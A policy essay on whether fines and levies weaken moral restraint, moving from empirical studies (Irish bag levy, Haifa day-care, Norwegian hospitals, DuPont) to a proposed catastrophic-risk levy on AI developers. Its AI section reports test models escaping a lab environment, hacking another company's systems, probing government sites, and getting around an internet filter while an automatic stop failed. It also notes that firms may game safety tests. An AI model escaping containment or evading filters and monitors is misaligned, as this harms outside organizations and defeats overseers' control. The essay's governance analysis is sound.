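If smaller charges are more likely to backfire, plastic bag charges should backfire more often than carbon taxes, which are much larger. Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents a bag in 2002, and Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007), in *The Most Popular Tax in Europe?*, reported that shoppers' use of the bags fell by about 90 percent. Hardly anyone buying a trolley of groceries needs to save 15 cents, so the levy probably worked because shoppers had to decide at the till whether they wanted a bag. Shops had previously handed them out without asking.

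England began charging 5 pence for plastic bags in 2015. People quickly used fewer bags and became more supportive of the charge, according to *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior and Increased Support for Other Charges to Reduce Plastic Waste* (Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues, 2019). Those whose support grew also tended to become more willing to accept charges on other plastic waste. This suggests that paying for a bag did not make people feel they had done their part, since that feeling should have made them less interested in further measures.

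The English result is a correlation, and it might reflect a general rise in concern about plastic during those years. Supporting another charge is also different from disapproving of people who pay one. But the study counts against the fear that a low charge will satisfy voters and leave the government with less reason to do more. Andersson similarly notes that carbon taxes become more popular when people see evidence that they reduce emissions.

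### Households that paid to cancel their emissions

Harding and Rapson (2018), in *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, found a case that looks much more like relief of guilt. They used data from the Californian utility PG&E to study households that joined a programme promising to offset all the carbon emissions from their electricity. After joining, the households used 1 to 3 percent more electricity.

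Sandel predicted this behaviour for drivers who pay someone to plant trees, but Harding and Rapson point out that it is also consistent with ordinary rational choice. A person who turns off lights for the sake of the climate has no reason to keep doing so if the programme really cancels her emissions. She may care about the harm as much as before but believe that she isn't causing any.

The effect is also too small to cancel out the benefit unless fewer than about 3 percent of the offsets are real. Suppose a household emits 10 tons a year, and after joining it increases its use by 3 percent, which raises its emissions to 10.3 tons. If only a tenth of its offsets are real, they remove 1.03 tons and leave 9.27, still less than the original 10.

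These households volunteered, so they presumably cared more about the climate than their neighbours and had been limiting their power use more, which left them more room to increase it. Some may also have joined just as changes in their lives were raising their power use. A tax isn't presented as cancelling the harm, so a driver who pays it has less reason to feel that her emissions don't matter. People may be most likely to become less careful after paying if they think their money has repaired the damage.

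### Managers in the laboratory

Organizations might respond differently from consumers because managers are used to asking what a rule will cost. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, tested this by having participants play managers deciding whether to keep to an industry agreement on emissions. In two studies, those who faced a weak system of inspections and fines cooperated less than those who faced none.

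Tenbrunsel and Messick attributed this to how participants saw the decision. Participants who faced no sanctions tended to see the agreement as an ethical matter and kept their word, while those who faced sanctions tended to see it as a business matter, in which a small risk of a small fine did not justify the expense of cutting emissions.

The size of the sanction would then matter. Suppose, using an invented figure, that people who see the decision as an ethical one cooperate 90 percent of the time whatever the penalty, while people who see it as a business one cooperate more often as the penalty rises.

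| | See an ethical decision | Cooperation among those who see a business decision | Overall cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 60% | 20% | 62% |
| Weak sanction | 30% | 30% | 48% |
| Strong sanction | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The weak sanction makes the business-minded managers behave slightly better, but it also makes half of the ethical managers business-minded. This is another way a charge can backfire, by removing more deterrence than it adds. This explanation fits Haifa's day-care centres better than British Columbia, where drivers had not agreed with anyone to use less petrol.

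Reminders from a regulator about what the rules are for may not restore the ethical view either. *Framing Effects in an Emissions Trading Experiment with Voluntary Compliance* (2011) describes a laboratory market in which participants reported their own "emissions". Experimenters inspected some of them at random and fined those who had reported too little. Participants complied less often when the instructions presented the game as an environmental problem than when they used neutral language, though the reason isn't obvious.

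Participants in such studies are also only pretending to be managers. A real manager has colleagues, a boss and a budget, and may have to defend her decision to neighbours who can smell the smoke.

### Norwegian hospitals and delayed patients

Hospitals often have patients who are well enough to leave but need a place in a care home. Until a place opens, they occupy beds that other patients could use, which doctors call bed-blocking. Some Norwegian hospitals fined the municipalities responsible for the care homes when patients stayed too long.

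In *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010) studied a change in the areas served by two large hospitals, which moved some care providers from a hospital that used fines to one that didn't. Bed-blocking fell after the move, although a purely selfish provider would have left its patients in hospital for longer once doing so was free.

This case is the closest real parallel among organizations to the day-care experiments, and a low fine alone can't explain the result. If a care home place costs a municipality $300 a day and the fine is $100, the municipality saves $200 a day by leaving a patient in hospital. Without the fine, it saves the full $300, so it has even less financial reason to move her. Something other than money must have changed. Care home staff may have gone back to seeing the offer of an empty bed as a favour to the hospital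 and its patients, or the new hospital may have been better at arranging discharges.

Holmås and colleagues therefore can't fully separate the fine's effect from those of other differences between the hospitals. Their result also differs from Haifa's, where parents kept coming late after the owners dropped the fine. The Norwegian providers improved once they no longer faced one. They were dealing with a new hospital that had never fined them, whereas the parents still dealt with the same owners and teachers. If the fine was responsible in both places, it may have damaged a particular relationship without reducing people's general willingness to cooperate.

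### Why pulp mills did more than the law required

*Social license and environmental protection*, by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, examines how law and public pressure affect pulp and paper mills. It describes a "social license" that constrains companies to meet society's expectations, whether or not the law requires it. A mill can lose this license by making a town smell or turning a river brown, even if every discharge is within its permit.

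*Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance* examined 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Over about 30 years, stricter regulations and growing political pressure brought large improvements, and the mills became more alike. Many went beyond what the regulations required.

If managers regarded a legal limit as permission to pollute up to the limit, they should have stopped cutting pollution once they met it. Some may have gone further for practical reasons. A mill that normally discharges much less than its permit allows is less likely to break the law on a bad day, and managers who expect tighter rules in five years may prefer to build for them now. But these reasons also depend on other people continuing to object, because neighbours who complain can damage a mill's reputation, bring in inspectors or persuade the government to tighten its permit.

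The evidence from the mills therefore supports one part of the stigma argument, that public disapproval can make a company pollute less than the law allows. It also shows that disapproval can survive decades of legal permission. But the mills were regulated mainly through rules and permits, so the evidence doesn't show whether disapproval would survive a charge. A town used to receiving $5 million a year from its mill might complain less, or it might ask why the mill still polluted enough to owe that much.

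Social pressure also depends on whether people know which company is responsible. The researchers later studied truck companies in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), whose title gives their conclusion about that industry. A pulp mill stays in one town for decades and everybody knows who owns it, but people who breathe the exhaust of a passing truck seldom know whose it was. Truck companies therefore face little public pressure that a charge could weaken.

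### Fines as a cost of business

Large companies are often accused of treating fines as a cost of doing business. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017) looks for evidence of this in internal documents from lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont. For years, DuPont released C8, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon. The damage eventually cost the company around $1 billion.

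The documents suggested that DuPont's managers had polluted despite understanding the danger. Shapira and Zingales concluded that polluting had been the profitable choice at the time, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught. Preventing the pollution would have cost less than the harm it did to others, but more than DuPont could expect to pay for it.

DuPont is a single company, and researchers could study it only because it had been caught and sued. It made this calculation without a charge, under the threat of liability, and a payment for every kilogram of C8 might have led it to decide differently. But the government would have had to know about the chemical first, and DuPont controlled most of the information.

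Investors don't seem to add much of a moral penalty. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies lost market value when news of their environmental violations came out, but only by about as much as the legal penalties. If customers and business partners had been abandoning the companies in disgust, the losses should have been larger.

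That seems to conflict with the pulp mills, where reputation mattered. The two findings are consistent if disapproval affects large companies mostly through the government. Angry neighbours rarely stop buying paper from the local mill, but they can get its permit changed. If a charge led the public to stop asking the government for stricter rules, it could then weaken a large company's restraint without changing how its managers feel.

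These studies do not show whether fines make large companies care less. To find out, a researcher would need to compare similar companies with and without a fine, as the day-care experiments did with parents. Such comparisons are hard to make because governments rarely fine companies at random, and the companies they fine were usually behaving worse to begin with.

### Which charges backfired

Most of the charges on consumers reduced the harm. The clearest failures involved a weak sanction or a fine between parties who already had some obligation to each other. The size of the charge doesn't fully explain the difference. Ireland's 15-cent levy worked very well, as did the first 2.34 cents of British Columbia's tax, if the estimates are right. The fines in Haifa and in Tenbrunsel and Messick's studies were also small, but people behaved worse.

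People's earlier sense of obligation may matter more. Parents knew the teacher they kept waiting, the laboratory managers had an agreement to honour, and the Norwegian care homes shared patients with the hospital. Shoppers owed nobody anything for taking a free bag, and few drivers felt obliged to save petrol. In those cases, the charge added a reason to hold back, and there was little sense of obligation for it to weaken. The fines in Asnières worked even though parents knew the staff, but the town had also reminded parents what they owed them.

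For consumers, a fee is most likely to weaken the restraint of conscience, while a large company's restraint depends more on regulators, neighbours and its own engineers. The evidence on companies is also thinner. Economists have measured millions of drivers' purchases, but much of what they know about managers comes from a few mills, lawsuit documents and laboratory role-playing.

None of these harms was catastrophic, although pollution does kill people, and all of them happened often enough to count. A day-care owner could see within a month that her fine wasn't working, and British Columbia could check petrol sales every month and raise the tax every July. But a government that charged for a small chance of a catastrophe might collect the money for decades without learning whether payers had become more or less careful.

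## Whether a levy on AI developers would weaken the norm against imposing catastrophic risk

A levy can weaken the norm against imposing catastrophic risk only if AI developers hold that norm. In the Haifa daycare study, the researchers knew that about 95 percent of pick-ups had been on time before the fine. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI developers, so the evidence on whether they hold the norm comes from what their employees have signed, when the companies have stopped work, and which promises the companies have dropped.

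### Signs of restraint

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that the companies may be close to automating AI research. If that happens, the signatories wrote, AI could improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

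The statement is weaker evidence of a norm than its list of names suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it asks for the ability to slow down later and doesn't call for a pause. Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly endorses the statement and says its wording let people sign regardless of their views on the danger. A signature therefore shows that an employee wants it to be possible to slow down, but she may not think her colleagues are doing wrong by training models now.

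The statement may still have strengthened whatever norm exists. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. An engineer who knows that a thousand others in the industry share her worry has less to fear from raising it at work.

OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence, because delays cost money. In July, two of its test models escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company's internal system, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). By August 18, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI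 Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes a September 20 incident in which an internal OpenAI model, while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got around a weak internet filter to consult an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI resumed this kind of training on October 1, after an 11-day pause. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

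The day-care study left open whether fear or conscience was at work, and these pauses raise the same question. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has selfish reasons to stop, including avoiding lawsuits and new regulation. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, though it admitted that future models might find other ways out.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) cite this as an example of a company limiting a release to learn about the dangers. They say people often found such behaviour implausible when they first presented their work. But in their economic model, even a self-interested developer will test cautiously if it would suffer enough of the harm itself.

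### Signs of weakness

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition was enough to weaken a written promise from a company that had made safety part of its identity, without any government charging it for the risk.

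The staff statement likewise says that each company and country has strong competitive reasons not to slow down alone. Reuters reported that OpenAI agreed with the statement's aim but expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future".

In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Most norms can't be enforced in court either, so the accord could still work as a norm if a company that broke it lost employees, customers or political support. No company has yet tested whether that would happen.

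Public disapproval is harder to measure because people may be angry with AI companies over jobs or electricity bills without thinking about catastrophe. A levy on catastrophic risk would not address those complaints.

The evidence fits a narrow norm that a developer should not carry on as usual just after its safeguards have failed. There is much less evidence of a norm against imposing any chance of catastrophe at all, because the signatories' employers still train frontier models. A levy therefore has little general disapproval to weaken. The thing worth protecting is the willingness of engineers and directors to stop a particular run that has gone wrong.

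### How a levy could weaken that restraint

Like the parents in Haifa, directors might become less careful once they think they know the worst that can happen to them. To take invented figures, suppose they think a reckless training run carries a 1 in 100 chance of a forced shutdown that would cost the company $500 billion. That risk would deter them as much as a $5 billion charge. If a $1 billion levy convinced them that the government would never do more than charge them, they would have only a fifth as much reason to avoid the run.

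A levy need not convince them of this, but Trout's scheme would push them towards it. Trout sees an advantage in replacing large, uncertain costs after a disaster with "manageable and certain" ones beforehand. But the uncertainty may be part of why directors are cautious, and the indemnity would remove much of it.

The levy would also give managers an answer to critics. If an engineer objected to a run, her manager could reply that independent experts had assessed the danger, the government had set a fee and the company had paid it. This sounds more respectable than saying competitors are doing the same thing. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may treat a tax as a "moral license" instead of a reason to change what they do. They worry about this most where money can't undo the harm, such as in unsafe AI development. Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments with weak sanctions are the closest evidence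 that managers might think this way, though the participants were only playing the role of managers.

A low fee could also mislead people about the risk. If experts wrongly put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, a fee based on that estimate would spread their mistake. The developers' own researchers might doubt the estimate, since they know more about their models than the government does, but new recruits, investors and voters would have less reason to.

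The government's need for money could also weaken restraint. Faivre and Cen report that the US government set aside up to $10 million in 2026 for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A single $1 billion fee would fund the centre at that level for a century. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a steady source of money for oversight that governments now struggle to afford, and they point out that fees from tobacco companies help pay for tobacco regulation. But an agency funded by fees for training runs would lose income whenever it stopped one, and the finance ministry might press a developer to restart a run it had paused for safety reasons.

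Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the agency a fixed budget and paying the levy into the general treasury. The government would still want the money, but the officials deciding whether to halt a training run wouldn't depend on it for their salaries.

### How a levy could strengthen it

AI developers already expose outsiders to danger without paying a levy. UA.News reports in *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its AI agents. Those organizations had no say in whether OpenAI trained the agents.

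A levy might help conscientious companies withstand competition. Suppose the developer whose correct fee is $1 billion a year could halve its risk by buying a safeguard for $300 million a year. It buys the safeguard, and an otherwise identical rival doesn't.

| | Careful company pays | Rival pays | Careful company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | $300 million | $0 | $300 million behind |
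| Correct levy on both | $800 million | $1 billion | $200 million ahead |
| Correct levy on the careful company only | $800 million | $0 | $800 million behind |

If both companies pay the correct levy, their directors no longer have to choose between conscience and competitive position. Rivers and Schaufele suggested that drivers in British Columbia might be more willing to cut back once everyone had to pay. AI companies might react similarly, and their staff have already said that one of their main problems is the pressure not to slow down unless competitors do too.

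The last row shows how a national levy could do the opposite. A foreign rival that paid nothing would gain on the careful company, and developers might move their training abroad. Faivre and Cen call this leakage. The world would face the same danger, but the country charging the levy would have less control over it.

By imposing a levy, a government would also officially recognize that exposing people to a catastrophe is a harm, even when the catastrophe doesn't happen. No current law puts a price on that exposure. Kim's malzene experiment gives some reason to think that such a charge wouldn't make people excuse the companies that paid it, but her participants had no doubt that malzene was harmful. Many people doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. They might take the levy as a warning from a government that knows more than they do, or dismiss it as an excuse to raise money.

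Developers might even advertise the levy. Faivre and Cen observe that companies often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. A company that paid the largest risk levy in the industry could hint to investors that it had the most capable model. If customers found that impressive, the levy would bring the company prestige rather than stigma.

Defenders can reply that the developer's feelings matter less if the charge is large enough. Sammet and Wale, in an AI governance hackathon, proposed a tax meant to discourage companies from training the most dangerous models. Their formula multiplies the amount of training data by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. They set the rate so that a model like the original ChatGPT would owe $1 billion, or 200 times what they took to be its training cost, while a small model for detecting skin cancer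 would owe almost nothing.

But a $1 billion charge would not stop today's largest developers from training. It is less than 2 percent of the annualized revenue that Reuters reported for Anthropic in August 2026. A charge would have to rise with the companies' wealth to prevent training, but it has to fall when a company becomes safer if the aim is to encourage safeguards.

Sammet and Wale also considered a tax that rises steeply with model size, so that it would hit only the most dangerous models, but they saw that a technical advance could defeat it. Suppose the tax on a dangerous model is $1 trillion, and someone then finds a way to build an equally dangerous one at half the size. If the tax rises in proportion to size, the developer would still owe $500 billion, which nobody would pay. If it rises steeply enough, the developer might owe only $1 million. A tax that rises more gradually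 is safer when officials don't know exactly where the danger begins.

### What happens when the fee is wrong

Much also depends on setting the levy correctly. At the correct level, it gives the company a financial reason to buy the $300 million safeguard even if its managers have no conscience.

If officials underestimate the risk tenfold and set the fee at $100 million, halving the risk would save the company $50 million in fees, so a $300 million safeguard would leave it $250 million worse off. The public would still be better off with the safeguard, because it removes $500 million of expected harm, more than it costs. But the company would now buy it only because of the norm or some other rule.

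Liability changes these figures a little because, as the first section showed, it already makes halving the risk worth $25 million a year to the developer. The norm has to supply whatever incentive to reduce the risk the money doesn't provide.

| | The safeguard saves the company | The norm must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| No levy, company liable | $25 million | $275 million |
| Levy ten times too low, company liable | $75 million | $225 million |
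| Levy ten times too low, with indemnity | $50 million | $250 million |
| Correct levy, with indemnity | $500 million | Nothing |

Suppose that before the levy, conscience and the fear of disgrace were together worth $280 million to the company, just enough for it to buy the safeguard. After the low levy, it still buys the safeguard unless the norm loses more than $55 million of its force, or about a fifth. If the government also promises to cover the damage, a loss of just over $30 million, or about a ninth, is enough for the company to skip the safeguard. A government that does both therefore has very little margin for misjudging how much the levy will weaken the norm.

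Even if the levy is only 60 percent of the correct fee, halving the risk saves the company $300 million, enough to break even on the safeguard without the norm. But it is hard to know whether a fee for catastrophic risk would be even that accurate. Faivre and Cen describe the chance and the expected harm as "inherently speculative", and experts' estimates could easily differ tenfold.

Too high a fee could lead the company to overspend on safeguards, stop useful research or leave the country. With a fee of $10 billion, for example, it would spend up to $5 billion on a safeguard worth $500 million to the public.

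Even an accurate fee may not reward a company for adopting the safeguard. If Trout's fee depended only on computing power, two companies that trained equally large models would pay the same even if one had halved its risk with the $300 million safeguard. The fee might fall later if the experts surveyed under his scheme concluded that the whole industry had become safer, but it would fall for the careful company's rivals too. To reward the company itself, officials would have to assess its safeguards. Trout mentions an individualized fee, so his scheme could allow for this.

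A levy could charge less when a model performs well on safety tests. Faivre and Cen warn that firms may then learn to pass the tests while changing little about the danger. A strong norm would be most useful here, because an engineer who cares about the risk, and not only about the discount, will tell the assessors what the tests missed.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

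Guerreiro and colleagues find a problem with taxes that remains even if the government is right about the danger. It arises when developers honestly believe that their products are safer than society thinks. Their analysis, which has not yet been peer reviewed, does not include norms.

In the model, a developer with a new AI system can either release it to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. The developer may learn from the trial how harmful the system is, and then decides whether to release it widely or withdraw it. The harm to others grows with the number of users, and the developer bears little or none of it.

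One kind of tax charges for harm after it happens, so whether it deters a developer depends on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a release would earn $2 billion and society puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If the developer puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, it expects to owe only $1 billion and goes ahead. It would do so even if it could pay the full $10 trillion, and it would have even less reason to hold back if it couldn't.

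A tax charged in advance does better, since the government can use its own estimate. A developer facing a certain bill of $10 billion doesn't release the system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax can get the final decision right. The best tax is zero if the system does more good than harm, and all of the developer's revenue if it does more harm, so that releasing a harmful system earns the developer nothing.

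Testing is harder to tax correctly. An optimistic developer might think its system has a 90 percent chance of passing the trial, while the regulator thinks the chance is 50 percent. If passing is worth $2 billion, a conclusive trial is worth $1.8 billion by the developer's estimate and $1 billion by the regulator's. The developer therefore wants to run a larger trial than the regulator would, exposing more people to an untested system. The regulator could correct this by taxing more optimistic developers at a higher rate, but it can't see what they believe. If it asks, they have a reason to understate their optimism to lower their tax.

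Trout's scheme gives developers the opposite reason to lie, since they save money by calling their work safe. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the government already has its own estimate of the harm, and the extra charge corrects for the developer's optimism. If a government used both schemes, developers might describe the risk as low in one questionnaire and high in the next.

A single tax rate has to suit an average level of optimism, so the most confident developers would test on too many people and the least confident on too few. A limit works better in the model because every developer wants at least as many test users as the regulator does. The regulator can set a maximum, and every developer will choose exactly that number without having to reveal its beliefs. After the trial, the regulator approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

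Guerreiro and colleagues add that a tax could achieve the same result if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit. By Cooter's test, such a tax looks more like a sanction than a price, because the cost jumps at the limit. Their objection therefore applies to taxes that work like prices and doesn't rule out payments that enforce a limit.

The model evaluates every outcome using society's estimate of the danger, so it can't help if the regulator is wrong. It also links harm to the number of users, but OpenAI's models caused trouble before the public could use them. And a trial is useful only if the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. If a release is irreversible, as when anyone can download a copy, the best policy in the model is simply to allow the safe systems and forbid the others.

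A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. The commenter argued that a carbon tax suits billions of people who each do a little harm, but perhaps fewer than five companies could win the race to build the most advanced AI, and no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance it. An international body could ask each of them to get permission before training. The commenter also argued that the first company to reach a new level of capability does most of the damage, so a tax on later copies would come too late.

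### A levy combined with a limit and liability

Few supporters of a charge want to rely on it alone. Faivre and Cen want taxes to complement other rules, because a tax makes harmful conduct more expensive without requiring a company to stop it. Trout writes that his programme is not meant to fully replace regulation. In his later article, he says more bluntly that the flat oil tax that pays for spills is reasonable only alongside stringent regulation.

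Legislators could still pass a levy without the rules that are supposed to accompany it. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority, while most other bills can need a larger one. Tax officials also know how to collect money from companies, whereas few governments have enough people who can inspect a frontier model. The levy might therefore take effect years before the rules do. During those years, paying it would be the only thing the law required of a developer, which is the situation the critics fear most.

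A safer design would first ban some actions outright, even for developers who pay the levy. Officials can't measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe directly, so the law would need limits that inspectors can check. OpenAI already says that it's responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A government could require this by law, along with a working automatic stop, and forbid developers from continuing a run after a model has escaped its containment.

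The incident of September 20 shows why a levy couldn't do what a prohibition does. At $1 billion a year, the levy for the two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped the run would have been about $285,000, the same as for any other two and a half hours. Under a prohibition, those hours would differ from the rest because a director who let the run continue would be breaking the law.

The levy would then apply to the risk that remains within the limit. A company that added the $300 million safeguard would pay less if assessors could confirm that it reduced the risk. OpenAI has begun preparing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Independent assessors could examine these arguments and set the discount, though they would need access to the company's systems and could not have a financial stake in granting a larger discount.

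The company would also remain liable for any disaster. As the table showed, this liability adds little deterrence for the worst outcomes, but it would keep the company from arguing that its payment settled everything. It would also leave directors unsure of the worst that could happen to them. The government would have to say openly that paying the levy gives a company neither immunity nor approval.

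Critics of charges tend to overlook a weakness in this design. In Kim's survey, people thought better of a company that kept within a legal limit than of one that paid a tax on the same pollution. A developer that satisfied inspectors could say that the government had found it safe, and the public might find that more reassuring than proof that it had paid a levy. If so, the prohibition could reduce concern about the remaining risk more than the levy would. That danger seems worth accepting because the prohibition would also prevent some of the most dangerous runs, but adding a legal limit isn't a complete remedy for lost stigma.

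Combining the rules could also place too much trust in one agency. Faivre and Cen point out that AI companies are rich and technically skilled, while the people a tax is supposed to help are scattered and hard to organize. The companies would lobby for a high risk limit, a low fee and generous discounts. A requirement to publish the risk estimates and the reasons for each discount would at least let outside researchers object.

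### What remains to be tested

The argument about AI relies on several steps that nobody has checked. None of the experiments on fines, fees and taxes involved an AI levy. Faivre and Cen raise the moral license as a possibility but don't measure it. Guerreiro and colleagues leave conscience out of their model.

The claims that a levy would make engineers less willing to object and that it would make the public more critical are therefore both extrapolations. The figure of $280 million for the strength of the norm is invented, as is the assumption that a levy would remove any particular share of it. Readers can use the $300 million example to work out how much erosion would be too much, but not to predict how much would occur.

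Researchers could test some of this before any government passes a law. They could ask engineers at AI companies to review a fictional training run after a containment failure. Some engineers would read that the company had paid no levy, others that it had paid a small or a large one, and others that it had also received an indemnity. They would then decide whether to approve the run, delay it or report it to a regulator. Their answers would be hypothetical, but they would come from the people whose restraint a levy might weaken.

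If a country introduced a levy, the most useful evidence would be whether developers changed how they paused runs after containment failures. Regulators could require developers to record every containment failure, how long the run continued afterwards and who decided to restart it. The records would need to start at least a year before the first payment so that regulators could compare developers' behaviour before and after the levy.
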